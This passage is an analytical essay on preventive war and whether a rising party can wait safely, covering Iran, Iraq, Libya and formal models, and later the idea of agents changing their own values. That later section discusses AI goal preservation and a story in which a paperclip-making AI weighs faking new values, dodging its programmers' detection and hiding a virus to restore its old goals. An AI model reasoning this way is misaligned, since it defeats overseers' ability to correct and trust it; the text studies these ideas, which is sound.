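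In *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, Spaniel (2015) uses this situation to explain why some states cannot negotiate an end to a weapons programme. If preventive war is never an option, the two states can reach a deal in which the adversary makes concessions so that its rival does not build. The concessions have to continue because the rival could always start building later. But if the adversary will be able to threaten war in future, it can stop making concessions then, and the rival will no longer dare to build. Here the adversary is the one that cannot credibly promise to continue the deal, and the rival, foreseeing this, builds while it can.

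Spaniel (2019) applies the argument to the first Soviet nuclear weapon, tested in 1949. After the Second World War the United States was too exhausted to credibly threaten preventive war, but Moscow had reason to worry that this would change. Consistent with this account, in 1945 Churchill's advisers dismissed a plan for a surprise attack on Soviet forces as infeasible, but by 1962 Kennedy was prepared to risk war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

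Besides being exhausted, the United States in the late 1940s lacked the aerial photography that later made a precise strike on Cuba possible. Both conditions protected the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union might have built the bomb just as quickly against an adversary that was not exhausted but could not find Soviet facilities.

### Iran

Iran is a hard case for deferral because it had no nuclear weapon when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". According to Roll Call (2026), she added that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in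 2003.

Iran did have much of what it would need to build a bomb, including 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said this was enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran has long insisted that its programme is peaceful, but the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, has said the stock has no credible civilian justification.

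Governments and experts disagreed about how near Iran was to a weapon. Israel warned of a point of no return, but *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reported a US intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a chosen target. President Trump said that Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb, while experts consulted by Sherman (2025) estimated that one ready to launch would take between a few months and two years. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things, since enriching the uranium further would take much less time than building a warhead and a means of delivery.

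The effect of the strikes was disputed too. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* describes a leaked assessment in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by perhaps a few months. Gabbard said rebuilding would take years.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Khamenei. Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. Yet in written testimony that March, quoted by Time (2026), Gabbard said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. She also told senators, according to Al-Monitor (2026), that Iran "maintained intention" to do so, and CIA director John Ratcliffe said it was rebuilding its missile arsenal at an alarming rate.

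After two months of war, US intelligence still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon, as it had the previous summer, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. In October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025. But inspectors could not enter those sites, and in November Iran's deputy foreign minister refused them access until the war had definitively ended, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

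Without access, the IAEA could not say where the enriched uranium was. In its November report, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency said it could not rule out diversion to a weapons programme. So there is fairly good evidence that Iran was not rebuilding its known sites, but only weak evidence about hidden work.

How much this counts against deferral depends on whether Iran was waiting to build a weapon. It never announced such a plan. But it had stopped short of a weapon while keeping many of the means to make one, so an adversary could reasonably fear that it was waiting. Israel warned of a point of no return and treated June 2025 as close to the last chance to act, which is the same reasoning as in the foresight objection.

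Iran may well have already crossed the threshold, because Israel cared about the enriched uranium and not only about a finished bomb. But if the threshold is defined as whatever level provokes a strike, no one can be struck below it, and the third premise becomes true by definition. A party that plans to wait needs to know that level in advance, and for Iran it turned out to be well short of a weapon.

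The 2026 attack is harder to explain this way. Iran's enrichment programme was weaker than in June 2025, and US intelligence had seen no attempt to restore it. But Washington had several aims, including regime change, and Iran's weakness may have made a second attack look low-risk. The 2026 war is therefore unclear evidence about threats meant only to prevent a bomb. It does show that losing capabilities does not guarantee a state's safety when its adversary has other reasons to fight.

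Iran also had no clear date when the threat would end. In November 2026 US secretary of state Marco Rubio said victory meant Iran could "never" have a nuclear weapon, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Rubio praised Trump for acting instead of leaving the problem to his successor. A threatened state might hope to outlast a hostile president, but a president who expects that has a reason to act before leaving office. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that in early December, with negotiations deadlocked, Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

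### North Korea

North Korea built the nuclear weapons that Iran stopped short of building. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. No state has since attacked it to remove its weapons. The contrast with Iran seems to show that a threatened state should build nuclear weapons as quickly as possible.

But North Korea was already dangerous to attack before it had a bomb. Its artillery could reach Seoul, and it had an alliance treaty with China. That protection would have made waiting safer too, so its survival is stronger evidence that a strike was dangerous than that crossing the nuclear threshold early was wise.

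Iran could not easily have copied it. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, and they would probably have noticed if Iran had rushed to make weapons-grade uranium there. Israel or the United States might then have had time to strike before Iran had a usable weapon.

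## What the adversary can infer from restraint

An adversary often knows a good deal about its rival's weapons but much less about what the rival will want once it is strong. The rival's restraint while weak may not reveal this. A rival with compatible aims and one that is only waiting for the lapse may behave in the same way, because the first has no reason to provoke the adversary and the second has a strong reason not to.

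*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) defines two states' aims as compatible when one can achieve its goals without getting in the way of the other's. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had done little to challenge the American-led order. But American observers knew that a hostile China would have behaved just as well, because cooperation spared it from containment while its economy grew. They could therefore infer little about China's later plans from its good conduct.

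Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the party is only waiting and has not changed its values. If the party would certainly stay below the threshold in either case, ten years of restraint leave that estimate at 30 percent. Restraint can lower the estimate only if a waiting party would sometimes cross the threshold.

### When the party can arm in secret

The adversary has a harder problem if it can't tell whether the party is staying below the threshold. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this situation in *Known Unknowns*. The threatened party moves first and decides whether to pay for a military programme that will make it stronger in the next period. The adversary may or may not detect the programme. It then either attacks or proposes a division of whatever is in dispute, which the party can accept or fight.

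If the adversary detects every arms programme and would rather attack than face a stronger rival, the party does not arm, and the commitment problem does not lead to war. But if a programme can be hidden, a party that expected an attack only on clear evidence would be tempted to arm in secret. The adversary knows this, so it cannot treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety, and it may attack a party that has no programme.

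In a hypothetical example, the party gets 10 if it stays weak and the adversary leaves it alone, and 0 if the adversary attacks. A secret programme lowers the party's payoff by 2 and brings 28 if it succeeds. The adversary detects half of all programmes and attacks whenever it detects one. An attack harms the adversary a quarter as much as an armed rival would.

If the adversary attacked only when it detected a programme, the party would arm, because arming would be worth 0.5 × 28 − 2 = 12 to it. If the adversary always attacked, no party would start a programme, and the attacks would serve no purpose. In equilibrium, the party arms with probability 0.4, and an adversary that has detected nothing attacks half the time. That adversary puts the chance of a hidden programme at one in four, which is just enough to make an attack worthwhile. In 30 percent of all cases, it attacks a party that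 isn't arming.

The party would gain from being easier to inspect. If the adversary detected 60 percent of programmes, arming would be worth only 0.4 × 28 − 2 = 9.2, so the party would stay unarmed. Knowing this, the adversary would hold back, and the party would get 10. With half of all programmes escaping detection, the party gets only 5 on average, whether it arms or not. A party that intends to defer therefore has reason to admit inspectors. But inspectors can only show that it isn't arming now, which may not satisfy an adversary about to lose its last chance to strike.

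Debs and Monteiro also find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. A raid that delays a weapons programme by a year has little use if there is no programme, but a war that removes a government may settle the matter for much longer. In the example, suppose the effects of an attack last so long that the harm it does the adversary is only a tenth of the harm it prevents. The party now arms less often, with probability 0.18. An adversary that detects nothing still has to attack half the time, because otherwise the party would arm more. Attacks on unarmed parties rise from 30 to 41 percent of all cases.

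Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The US government thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be very dangerous, expected the war to be cheap, and couldn't rule out a hidden nuclear programme. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had argued in September 2002 that the US shouldn't wait for proof, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

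Rice's argument matches the model well, but other parts of the Iraq case don't. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August 2002 that there was no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so the administration either misread its evidence or overstated it. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and in early March they reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. This better detection should have weakened the case for war. Iraq is strong evidence that a state can be attacked over a programme it doesn't have, but weaker evidence that such an attack is rational.

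### When waiting looks like stalling

Sometimes the adversary can see that the other side is delaying but not why. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, models talks between an adversary and a party that is either rising or static. A rising party will become stronger if the talks drag on. A static party wants a quick settlement because the current terms are worse than its strength justifies.

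The party first decides whether to stall. Even if it doesn't, illness, poor communications or political upheaval may hold up the talks. The adversary sees the delay but not its cause, and either attacks or waits. If it waits, it learns which kind of party it faces, but by then a rising party has already grown stronger.

In Dong's illustrative figures, accidents delay 45 percent of honest negotiations. Suppose that rising would increase the share of the disputed prize a party can expect from war from 0.35 to 0.8. The adversary will then wait as long as it thinks the chance that the party is rising is below 44 percent. Any delay makes the adversary more suspicious, because rising parties always stall and static ones are delayed less than half the time. If the adversary initially puts the chance at about 26 percent, a single delay raises its estimate to 44 percent.

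Uncertainty about the cause of a delay can protect a party that is stalling or endanger one that is not. If the adversary's initial suspicion is below 26 percent, a rising party can stall and complete its rise in peace. Between 26 and 44 percent, the adversary attacks after any delay, even though it would wait if it knew the delay was accidental. It may then attack a static party that delayed only because its foreign minister was ill.

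Dong also considers talks with no fixed end, in which a rise takes an uncertain amount of time. Each new delay suggests stalling, but each period without a rise suggests that the party may not be rising. Suspicion grows only if accidental delays are rare enough that the evidence of stalling outweighs the evidence against a rise. Suppose that accidents again cause a delay 45 percent of the time and that a rising party has a one-in-five chance of completing its rise each period. An adversary whose suspicion starts at 10 percent will move to 16, 26, 38 and then 53 percent over four delays. If accidents caused a delay in honest talks 90 percent of the time, its suspicion would slowly fall.

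Many harmless states also stay weak for long periods, which is mildly encouraging for deferral. A long wait need not look suspicious unless the party keeps refusing things a harmless state would readily grant, such as access for inspectors.

Dong illustrates the model with two negotiations involving Japan. In August 1903, Japan began talks with Russia over Manchuria and Korea. Russia took 52 days to make its first counter-proposal and about six weeks to make its second. Its diplomats explained that the Emperor was on holiday, that the Empress was ill, and that they had to consult the viceroy at Port Arthur. Meanwhile, Russia was building railways and bases in the region. Japanese leaders concluded that Russia was playing for time, and Japan went to war in February 1904.

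In January 1915 Japan presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which would have given Japan control over important functions of the Chinese government. China stalled the negotiations. Foreign minister Lu Tseng-Tsiang pleaded poor health and a full schedule to reduce daily meetings to three a week, and his staff served tea and cigarettes so ceremoniously that this took up about an hour of each three-hour meeting. Meanwhile, Chinese officials leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. By early May both governments were pressing Japan to drop the harshest demands, and it did.

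Dong's explanation is that Japan expected Russia to grow much stronger but did not expect this of China. That is plausible, and some Japanese officers who resented the Chinese delays did call for force. But the cases differ in other ways. China was gaining diplomatic support, and a Japanese attack might have brought that support sooner. Stalling also did not free China from the threat, since it accepted the reduced demands under an ultimatum.

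### Why assurances are harder to believe than threats

A rising party can make a threat credible more easily than an assurance. If it is willing to fight over something while weak, it will probably be even more willing once it is strong. But its cooperation while weak may end as soon as it no longer fears the adversary. Yoder adds two reasons why an adversary may doubt even honest assurances.

The available ways of showing good intentions require sacrifices from honest parties too. A state can cut its forces, pass up easy conquests, or buy defensive weapons even when offensive ones would work better. Any of these may leave it exposed to other enemies. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about showing Iran how weak Iraq was than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. A party with compatible aims may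 therefore do only a little to prove them, and a hostile party can do that much too.

Threats are easier to make credible than assurances. Voters punish a leader who publicly threatens to fight and then backs down, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost, but a leader who really means to fight expects never to face it. Voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking an assurance, which is a promise of restraint toward a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which broken assurances produced smaller audience costs than broken threats, or none at all.

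An adversary may also misunderstand what a dispute is about. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect a desire for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping, or territory that matters to its national identity. The United States has much more reason to worry about military power and shipping than about resources or national identity. China therefore has an incentive to say that its motives are local, whether or not they are. Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as an attempt to unite ethnic Germans.

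A weak state's confrontations can mislead an adversary as much as its cooperation can, because the adversary may mistake a local quarrel for general hostility. In the late nineteenth century, the United States repeatedly clashed with Britain in the Western Hemisphere. As American power grew, the two countries settled these disputes largely in America's favour, and they turned out to agree on most of the issues Britain cared about most.

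Historical cases like these can illustrate the difficulty, but they cannot show how much an adversary learns from a rising power's actions compared with its words. *Can rising powers reassure?* (2025), a *Journal of Peace Research* article on foreign economic policy and perceptions of rising powers, notes that influential theories give a role to both behaviour and rhetoric, but that there is little rigorous evidence on their relative effects.

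### Making restraint more informative

An adversary can learn more from a rival's restraint if it makes pretending to be cooperative less rewarding. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) models an adversary that doesn't know whether its rival's interests conflict with its own. He finds that the adversary can benefit from hedging, meaning limited containment short of war. Because the rival faces some opposition even if it cooperates, a hostile rival gains less by hiding its aims. It may therefore pursue them immediately, so a rival that continues to cooperate is more likely to be harmless.

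Suppose a hostile party can either seize something worth 8 now or behave well and take something worth 12 later. It would rather wait, but if containment reduces the later gain to 6, it will act now and reveal itself. Suppose also that the adversary initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the party is hostile, and that containment would lead two thirds of hostile parties to reveal themselves. If the party keeps cooperating under containment, the chance that it is hostile falls to 0.10/0.80, or 12.5 percent.

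In Yoder's hedging model, cooperation can become informative enough to prevent a war even when the coming shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational in the model only when the adversary already knows that the rival's goals conflict with its own. This doesn't contradict Debs and Monteiro's model, in which both sides know that their interests conflict but are uncertain about arms.

The drawback of hedging is that it also restricts parties that mean the adversary no harm, so the adversary must keep containment mild enough that they still prefer to cooperate. Hedging is worse for a party that is deferring in order to pursue conflicting aims later, because it reduces what the party can gain by waiting. If the party has openly declared those aims, the adversary has no need to test its intentions and may simply strike.

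An adversary can also test its rival by withdrawing from a region and watching what the rival does there, since the rival then has less to fear from acting on its real aims. Yoder's 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, studies withdrawal and limited opposition in four historical cases. Britain withdrew from the Western Hemisphere around the turn of the twentieth century and grew closer to the United States, while American withdrawal from Eastern Europe was followed by the Cold War. The other two cases are British opposition to Germany in the 1890s and the lack of American opposition to the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

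Yoder concludes that the cases largely support his models, but that leaders mostly didn't realise that opposition or withdrawal could reveal a rival's intentions. A threatened party therefore can't count on its adversary to set up a useful test or to recognise the result.

### A state with a lead in AI

A state about to gain overwhelming power has an especially hard time reassuring others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if other governments feared that advanced AI would let it threaten their survival. They worry that a rival might attack because it believes AI will make this possible, though they don't assume that it will.

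American assurances face two problems. Present conduct and present penalties may mean little once the United States is far more powerful. Its aims may also change, because new leaders take office or because the same leaders want more once they can get it. An adversary may therefore fear the United States even if its present leaders are entirely sincere.

Patell and Guest adapt a standard signalling game to show why expensive gestures may fail. In the game, a state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses a signal. Its adversary sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the adversary does not attack, the state gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to use it against the adversary.

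Suppose each side would lose 5 in an attack, and an aggressive state would gain 20 by using its advantage, while a restrained state would gain nothing. A restrained state would give up as much as 5 to prevent the attack. An aggressive state would give up as much as 25, because it would avoid the loss of 5 and could then gain the 20. An aggressive state would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the sacrifice doesn't prove that the state is restrained. This applies to any loss that the state has to bear whatever it does later.

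A large enough penalty for using the advantage makes the adversary safe even though it still doesn't know what the state wants. If the penalty is at least 20, even an aggressive state has no reason to use its advantage. But it is hard to find a penalty that a dominant state would fear. Foreign governments may no longer be able to punish it, and its own voters may not object to a broken promise that benefits them. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei which, unlike the experiments Yoder cites, suggests that audience costs can make assurances credible. Even so, they doubt that reputation alone would be enough.

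One proposal is for a state to place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if it breaks its commitment. For instance, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But an aggressive state might take its assets back by force, and a loss that seems large today might seem small to a country that AI had made much richer.

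A more direct approach would be to make the attack impossible, for example with weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The adversary would then have to verify both that these limits worked and that the United States had no secret weapons without them. Patell and Guest present both this approach and escrow as speculative.

How long any such penalty lasts also matters for deferral. If it ends at the lapse, the adversary has no protection when it needs it, but if it lasts forever, the party may lose much of what it was waiting for. Patell and Guest suggest an intermediate arrangement, in which the escrow holds the assets for a considerable time after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI development, so that its rivals have time to negotiate new terms or catch up. A deferring party could use the same idea to give its adversary time to become secure by other means.

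Restraint also doesn't have to convince the adversary completely to prevent an attack. Suppose the adversary would lose 5 by attacking and 50 by becoming a victim of US dominance. It will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of becoming a victim is below 10 percent. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide such dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States will then achieve it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then abuse it, the overall risk is 12.5 percent. Persuading the adversary to lower only the last estimate to 30 percent would reduce the risk to 7.5 percent, which is enough to prevent an attack.

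Some measures could also raise the first two estimates. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for AI-derived weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are close, making a preventive attack more likely.

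## Changing one's own values to remove the reason for a strike

A party that waits quietly has trouble reassuring its adversary because its aims may be the same as before. It could remove the adversary's reason for fear by giving up those aims. But an agent judges every option, including replacing its values, by the values it has now. A state that wants territory will probably end up with less if it stops wanting it, so the change looks like a mistake by its present values.

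Most work on this puzzle concerns artificial agents, because a machine might be able to rewrite its goals directly and show others the result, both of which are hard for people and governments.

### The case for keeping one's goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. In a talk on the same subject, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against what it used to want.

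*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a general argument that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Bostrom thinks that software agents might care about this even more than about survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, if the others keep pursuing its goal. Threatening to destroy such an agent would put little pressure on it to change its goals unless the threat covered every copy.

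Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to examine what rational agents would do if their desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that preserve those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions to this tendency when an agent deals with other agents. Bostrom points out that an agent may miss good deals if its partners don't trust it to do its part. It might therefore make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify this. Others may also have preferences about the agent's goals, which gives it a reason to change those goals to please them.

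Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a system that has lost a war would rather accept modified goals that preserve something of the original ones than be completely destroyed. Similarly, a criminal system might agree to add law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. However, a defeated system has little left to bargain with. A party facing a preventive threat can change its goals earlier, while its adversary would still lose something by striking, so it may be able to keep more of what it wanted.

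### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes this kind of rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't neglect the means to any goal it has, because before the change it has not yet failed, and after the change the goal is no longer its own.

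Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she neglects nothing she wants by leaving it half finished. A critic who adapted this example from the paper argues in an online discussion that her mistake came on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and could see that she wouldn't get one without pressing the button. Southan and colleagues answer that instrumental rationality does not forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail.

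In the same discussion, Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that dropping the goal is not irrational. The dispute is therefore about what having a goal involves. If Marian wants the wall to be blue on Tuesday regardless of what she wants by then, she has chosen badly. Another participant compares two actions that each produce ten paperclips, one of which also switches the agent's goal to making cakes. The agent has a reason to prefer one action over the other if it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, but not if it considers only those ten.

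Southan denies that his argument depends on short-sighted agents. Even so, a party planning for the years after a lapse presumably cares about the future in the way that makes Marian's choice a mistake. If Southan is right, such a party could change its values without being irrational, but it would still need a reason to do so. Its adversary would also have less reason to rely on the new values, because rationality would not require the party to keep them either.

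### When the old values favour new ones

Miller and colleagues look for cases in which an agent has a positive reason to change. They give three conditions:

1. The agent expects the change to leave it better off as measured by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Others can observe at least part of its utility function.

They think the first condition is probably both necessary and sufficient, but that it will usually hold only if the other two do.

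The second condition rules out an agent that has nothing to fear, so an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goals. A rising party therefore has the most reason to change its values while it is weak, which is also when its adversary has the most reason to suspect that the change is fake.

The first condition initially seems impossible to meet. Let *U* be the old utility function and π the behaviour that best serves it, and let *U*′ and π′ be their new counterparts. If π′ served *U* better than π did, then π would not have been the best behaviour for *U*. It seems that the agent should keep *U* and adopt π′.

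Miller and colleagues reply that changing one's utility function is itself behaviour, and others may respond to it. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions. He will shoot his victim and destroy everything the victim values unless the victim adopts the goals he demands. Suppose that keeping the current utility function, *U*, is worth 0 to the victim, however he behaves, and that changing it is worth 50, both measured by *U*. The best behaviour, judged by *U*, then includes giving up *U*. The argument depends on the scanner, because if the villain could see only conduct, the victim could keep *U* and pretend to have changed until the villain left.

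AI systems might provide something like the scanner by showing others their code. If they wanted to keep the rest of their programming private, they could all let a program inspect them and report only their goals. An agent could also rewrite its code to make its goals easier to read.

Once agents can change their own values, refusing to do so becomes suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this ability to a spell that people could cast on themselves, at some cost, before a business negotiation. Everyone would recognise that the spell compelled them to tell the truth, so anyone who didn't cast it would seem less honest than if it didn't exist. Reputation would also matter less, because an agent that broke a promise could repair the damage by rewriting itself. Deferral would probably be more dangerous, since an adversary could ask why the deferring party had kept its old values.

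### What the change costs

The paperclip-making machine in Miller and colleagues' story first considers pretending to give its programmers' desires equal weight. It decides that they would be too likely to catch it, and actually gives their desires equal weight instead.

Suppose the machine would eventually make 100 million paperclips if it kept its old goal and was left alone, 50 million if it genuinely changed its goals, and none if the programmers caught it pretending and switched it off. The expected output from pretending is 100 million multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, so a genuine change produces more paperclips on average if the chance of detection is above one half. If the new goals reduced paperclip output by only a tenth, a chance of detection above 10 percent would be enough.

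In the running example, suppose a change of values convinces the adversary completely, so the party can cross the threshold immediately, but the party now devotes a share *s* of its power to things it did not previously care about. By the party's old values, this is worth 30 × (1 − *s*). Defiance is worth 30 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of a strike, so value change is better whenever *s* is smaller than *q*. It is better than permanent submission, which is worth 10, whenever *s* is below two thirds.

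The party may not need to give its adversary's welfare as much weight as its own former aims. Suppose that, once dominant, it could gain 20 by exploiting the adversary, who would lose 50. If it gives weight *w* to the adversary's welfare and 1 − *w* to its former aims, it will hold back when 50*w* is greater than 20(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above 2/7 (about 29 percent). Giving the adversary's welfare this much weight need not mean spending 29 percent of the party's power on the adversary, who may want little more than to be left alone. The party can therefore remove the reason for a strike while sacrificing fairly little of what it used to value.

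But each new concern reassures only those it covers. In the story, the machine realises that people other than its programmers might also fear it and switch it off. It then divides its concern equally between paperclips, its programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. A state with several worried neighbours might likewise have to care about the interests of all of them.

### One change after another

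A party that has changed its values may face a second threat, which it will judge by its new values. Miller and colleagues describe how this can lead to the opposite of what the party originally wanted. In their example, one AI wants only paperclips and another only thumbtacks. To build trust, both adopt a goal that values the two products equally, and each expects this to increase output of the product it originally wanted. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks, detests paperclips, and credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

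The table illustrates this with invented figures. Its last two columns give each outcome's value under the paperclip maker's original goal and under the goal it now shares with its ally.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Original goal | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alliance, before the third AI appears | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| War with the third AI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
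| Adopting the third AI's goal | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The alliance looks like a good decision because it promises 60 paperclips instead of 40. If the paperclip maker had kept its original goal, it would fight the third AI, since 20 paperclips are better than none. But under the shared goal, giving in is worth 50 and war only 20, so it gives in and ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips.

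Miller and colleagues propose that when the paperclip maker first changes its goals, it adopt a rule that it will change them again only if the new change is also an improvement by its original goal. With this rule, it would refuse the third AI's demand and fight. An agent could add such a rule with every change, so that each new change would have to be an improvement by all of its past utility functions.

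The remedy weakens the trust that the first change was supposed to create. Under its original goal, the paperclip maker still favours any later change that would produce more paperclips, so it has a reason to stop its future self from making the shared goal permanent. Its ally must then worry that the paperclip maker will stop valuing thumbtacks after the next revision. The ally could ask for its own veto to prevent this, but in the example it would still get a war and 20 thumbtacks, when it could have had peace and 100.

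An adversary that has made a preventive threat would have similar doubts. If a rule protects the party's old goal, that goal still partly determines what the party does later, when the adversary may be unable to respond.

A goal can also lose its importance gradually. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where falling slightly behind means death. An AI that cares more about treating its allies well attracts better allies, so all of them have to keep giving more weight to values like this, until hardly anything remains of their original goals. They might agree on a limit, but each would fear that the others were secretly exceeding it.

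The outcome need not be so bad, judged by the original goals. In the story, the machine ends up giving paperclips only a small percentage of its concern, but it has so many resources that it still makes an enormous number of them. Its allies also care a little about paperclips, because each has adopted some of the others' goals. A party that changes its values under threat may not get such an exchange, since an adversary can offer to hold back without adopting any of that party's goals.

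### Changes that may not last

An agent that genuinely changes its goals has a reason to protect the new ones, just as it once had a reason to protect the old ones. The machine that has come to care about people will not want to stop caring about them. But before changing, it might have hidden a virus near its code to restore its old goal later. This would be nearly ideal by the standard of the old goal, because the machine would be convincing for as long as it needed to be and would then go back to making paperclips.

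The changed machine in Miller and colleagues' story worries that its former self may have planted a virus. It remembers no such plan, but its former self might have falsified its memories. It uses considerable computing power to search for a virus and briefly considers destroying itself, but judges the risk too small to justify that. Such precautions increase the resources needed for value change, and the chance that they will fail makes the change less reassuring.

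Suppose, as in Patell and Guest's argument about restraint, that an adversary will hold back only if its risk of becoming a victim is below 10 percent. It is 95 percent confident that the party's change of values is genuine, and it thinks a genuine change has an 8 percent chance of being reversed. If a party with the old values would certainly exploit the adversary, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or about 12.6 percent. The adversary would have accepted either risk alone, but it strikes because the combined risk is above 10 percent.

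The adversary could tolerate more risk of the old values returning if it could still strike after seeing them return. It loses that protection when its option to strike lapses, so the new values must be most dependable from then on. Governments have no code that could hide a virus, but an election, a coup or a leader's death can bring back old aims without anyone planning it.

### Sour grapes

People often stop wanting what they can't have. In Aesop's fable, a fox that fails to reach some grapes decides they are sour. In his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story as the model for adaptive preferences, which adjust to a person's circumstances without the person intending it. He contrasted them with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less. The fox is an imperfect example because it seems to change its belief about the grapes.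 With a true adaptive preference, it would stop wanting grapes it knew to be sweet.

A state that has spent decades below the threshold might similarly come to think that military power isn't worth having. Miller and colleagues' machine compares its options and changes its goal because the old goal favours the change. The state doesn't make that comparison, and its founders might have been appalled by the result. Myerson's worry about teaching the poor to love poverty applies to the state but much less to the machine.

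Adaptive preferences may reassure an adversary because nobody adopts them as a trick, but they may disappear along with the circumstances that produced them. The fox may want the grapes again if someone lowers the branch, and a state may regain its ambitions soon after the lapse. An adversary could reasonably trust a party more if that party had deliberately changed its values and taken verifiable steps to make the change permanent.

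It is hard to tell whether a real government's values have changed, and harder to tell why. Leaders who adopt a policy under pressure may later come to believe in it. Libya and South Africa both gave up nuclear programmes, and in both cases it is difficult to separate a change of aims from a change of capabilities or policy.

### Libya

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. It had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March. In October, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's uranium enrichment programme. Early in 2004, the United States flew documents and important nuclear equipment out of the country.

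Officials in the Bush administration credited Libya's disarmament to the invasion of Iraq, which had shown what might happen to Libya. Others point out that Libya had offered to discuss its weapons in talks with American officials in 1999, when it badly wanted relief from sanctions. On either account, disarmament served aims that Gaddafi already had, chiefly staying in power and reviving the economy. Libya's capabilities and policy changed, but there is little evidence that his final goals did.

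His later conduct also suggests that he still wanted weapons of mass destruction. In late 2009 Libya delayed shipping its last highly enriched uranium to Russia, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained to American diplomats that the country had received too little in return for disarming. After Gaddafi's fall, international inspectors confirmed that he had hidden some chemical weapons, which he would have had little reason to do if he no longer wanted them.

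The bargain worked fairly well for Gaddafi for several years. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011, however, he used force against an uprising, and the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. A NATO air campaign helped the rebels overthrow him, and they killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said in March that the West had used disarmament as a trick to make Libya easier to invade.

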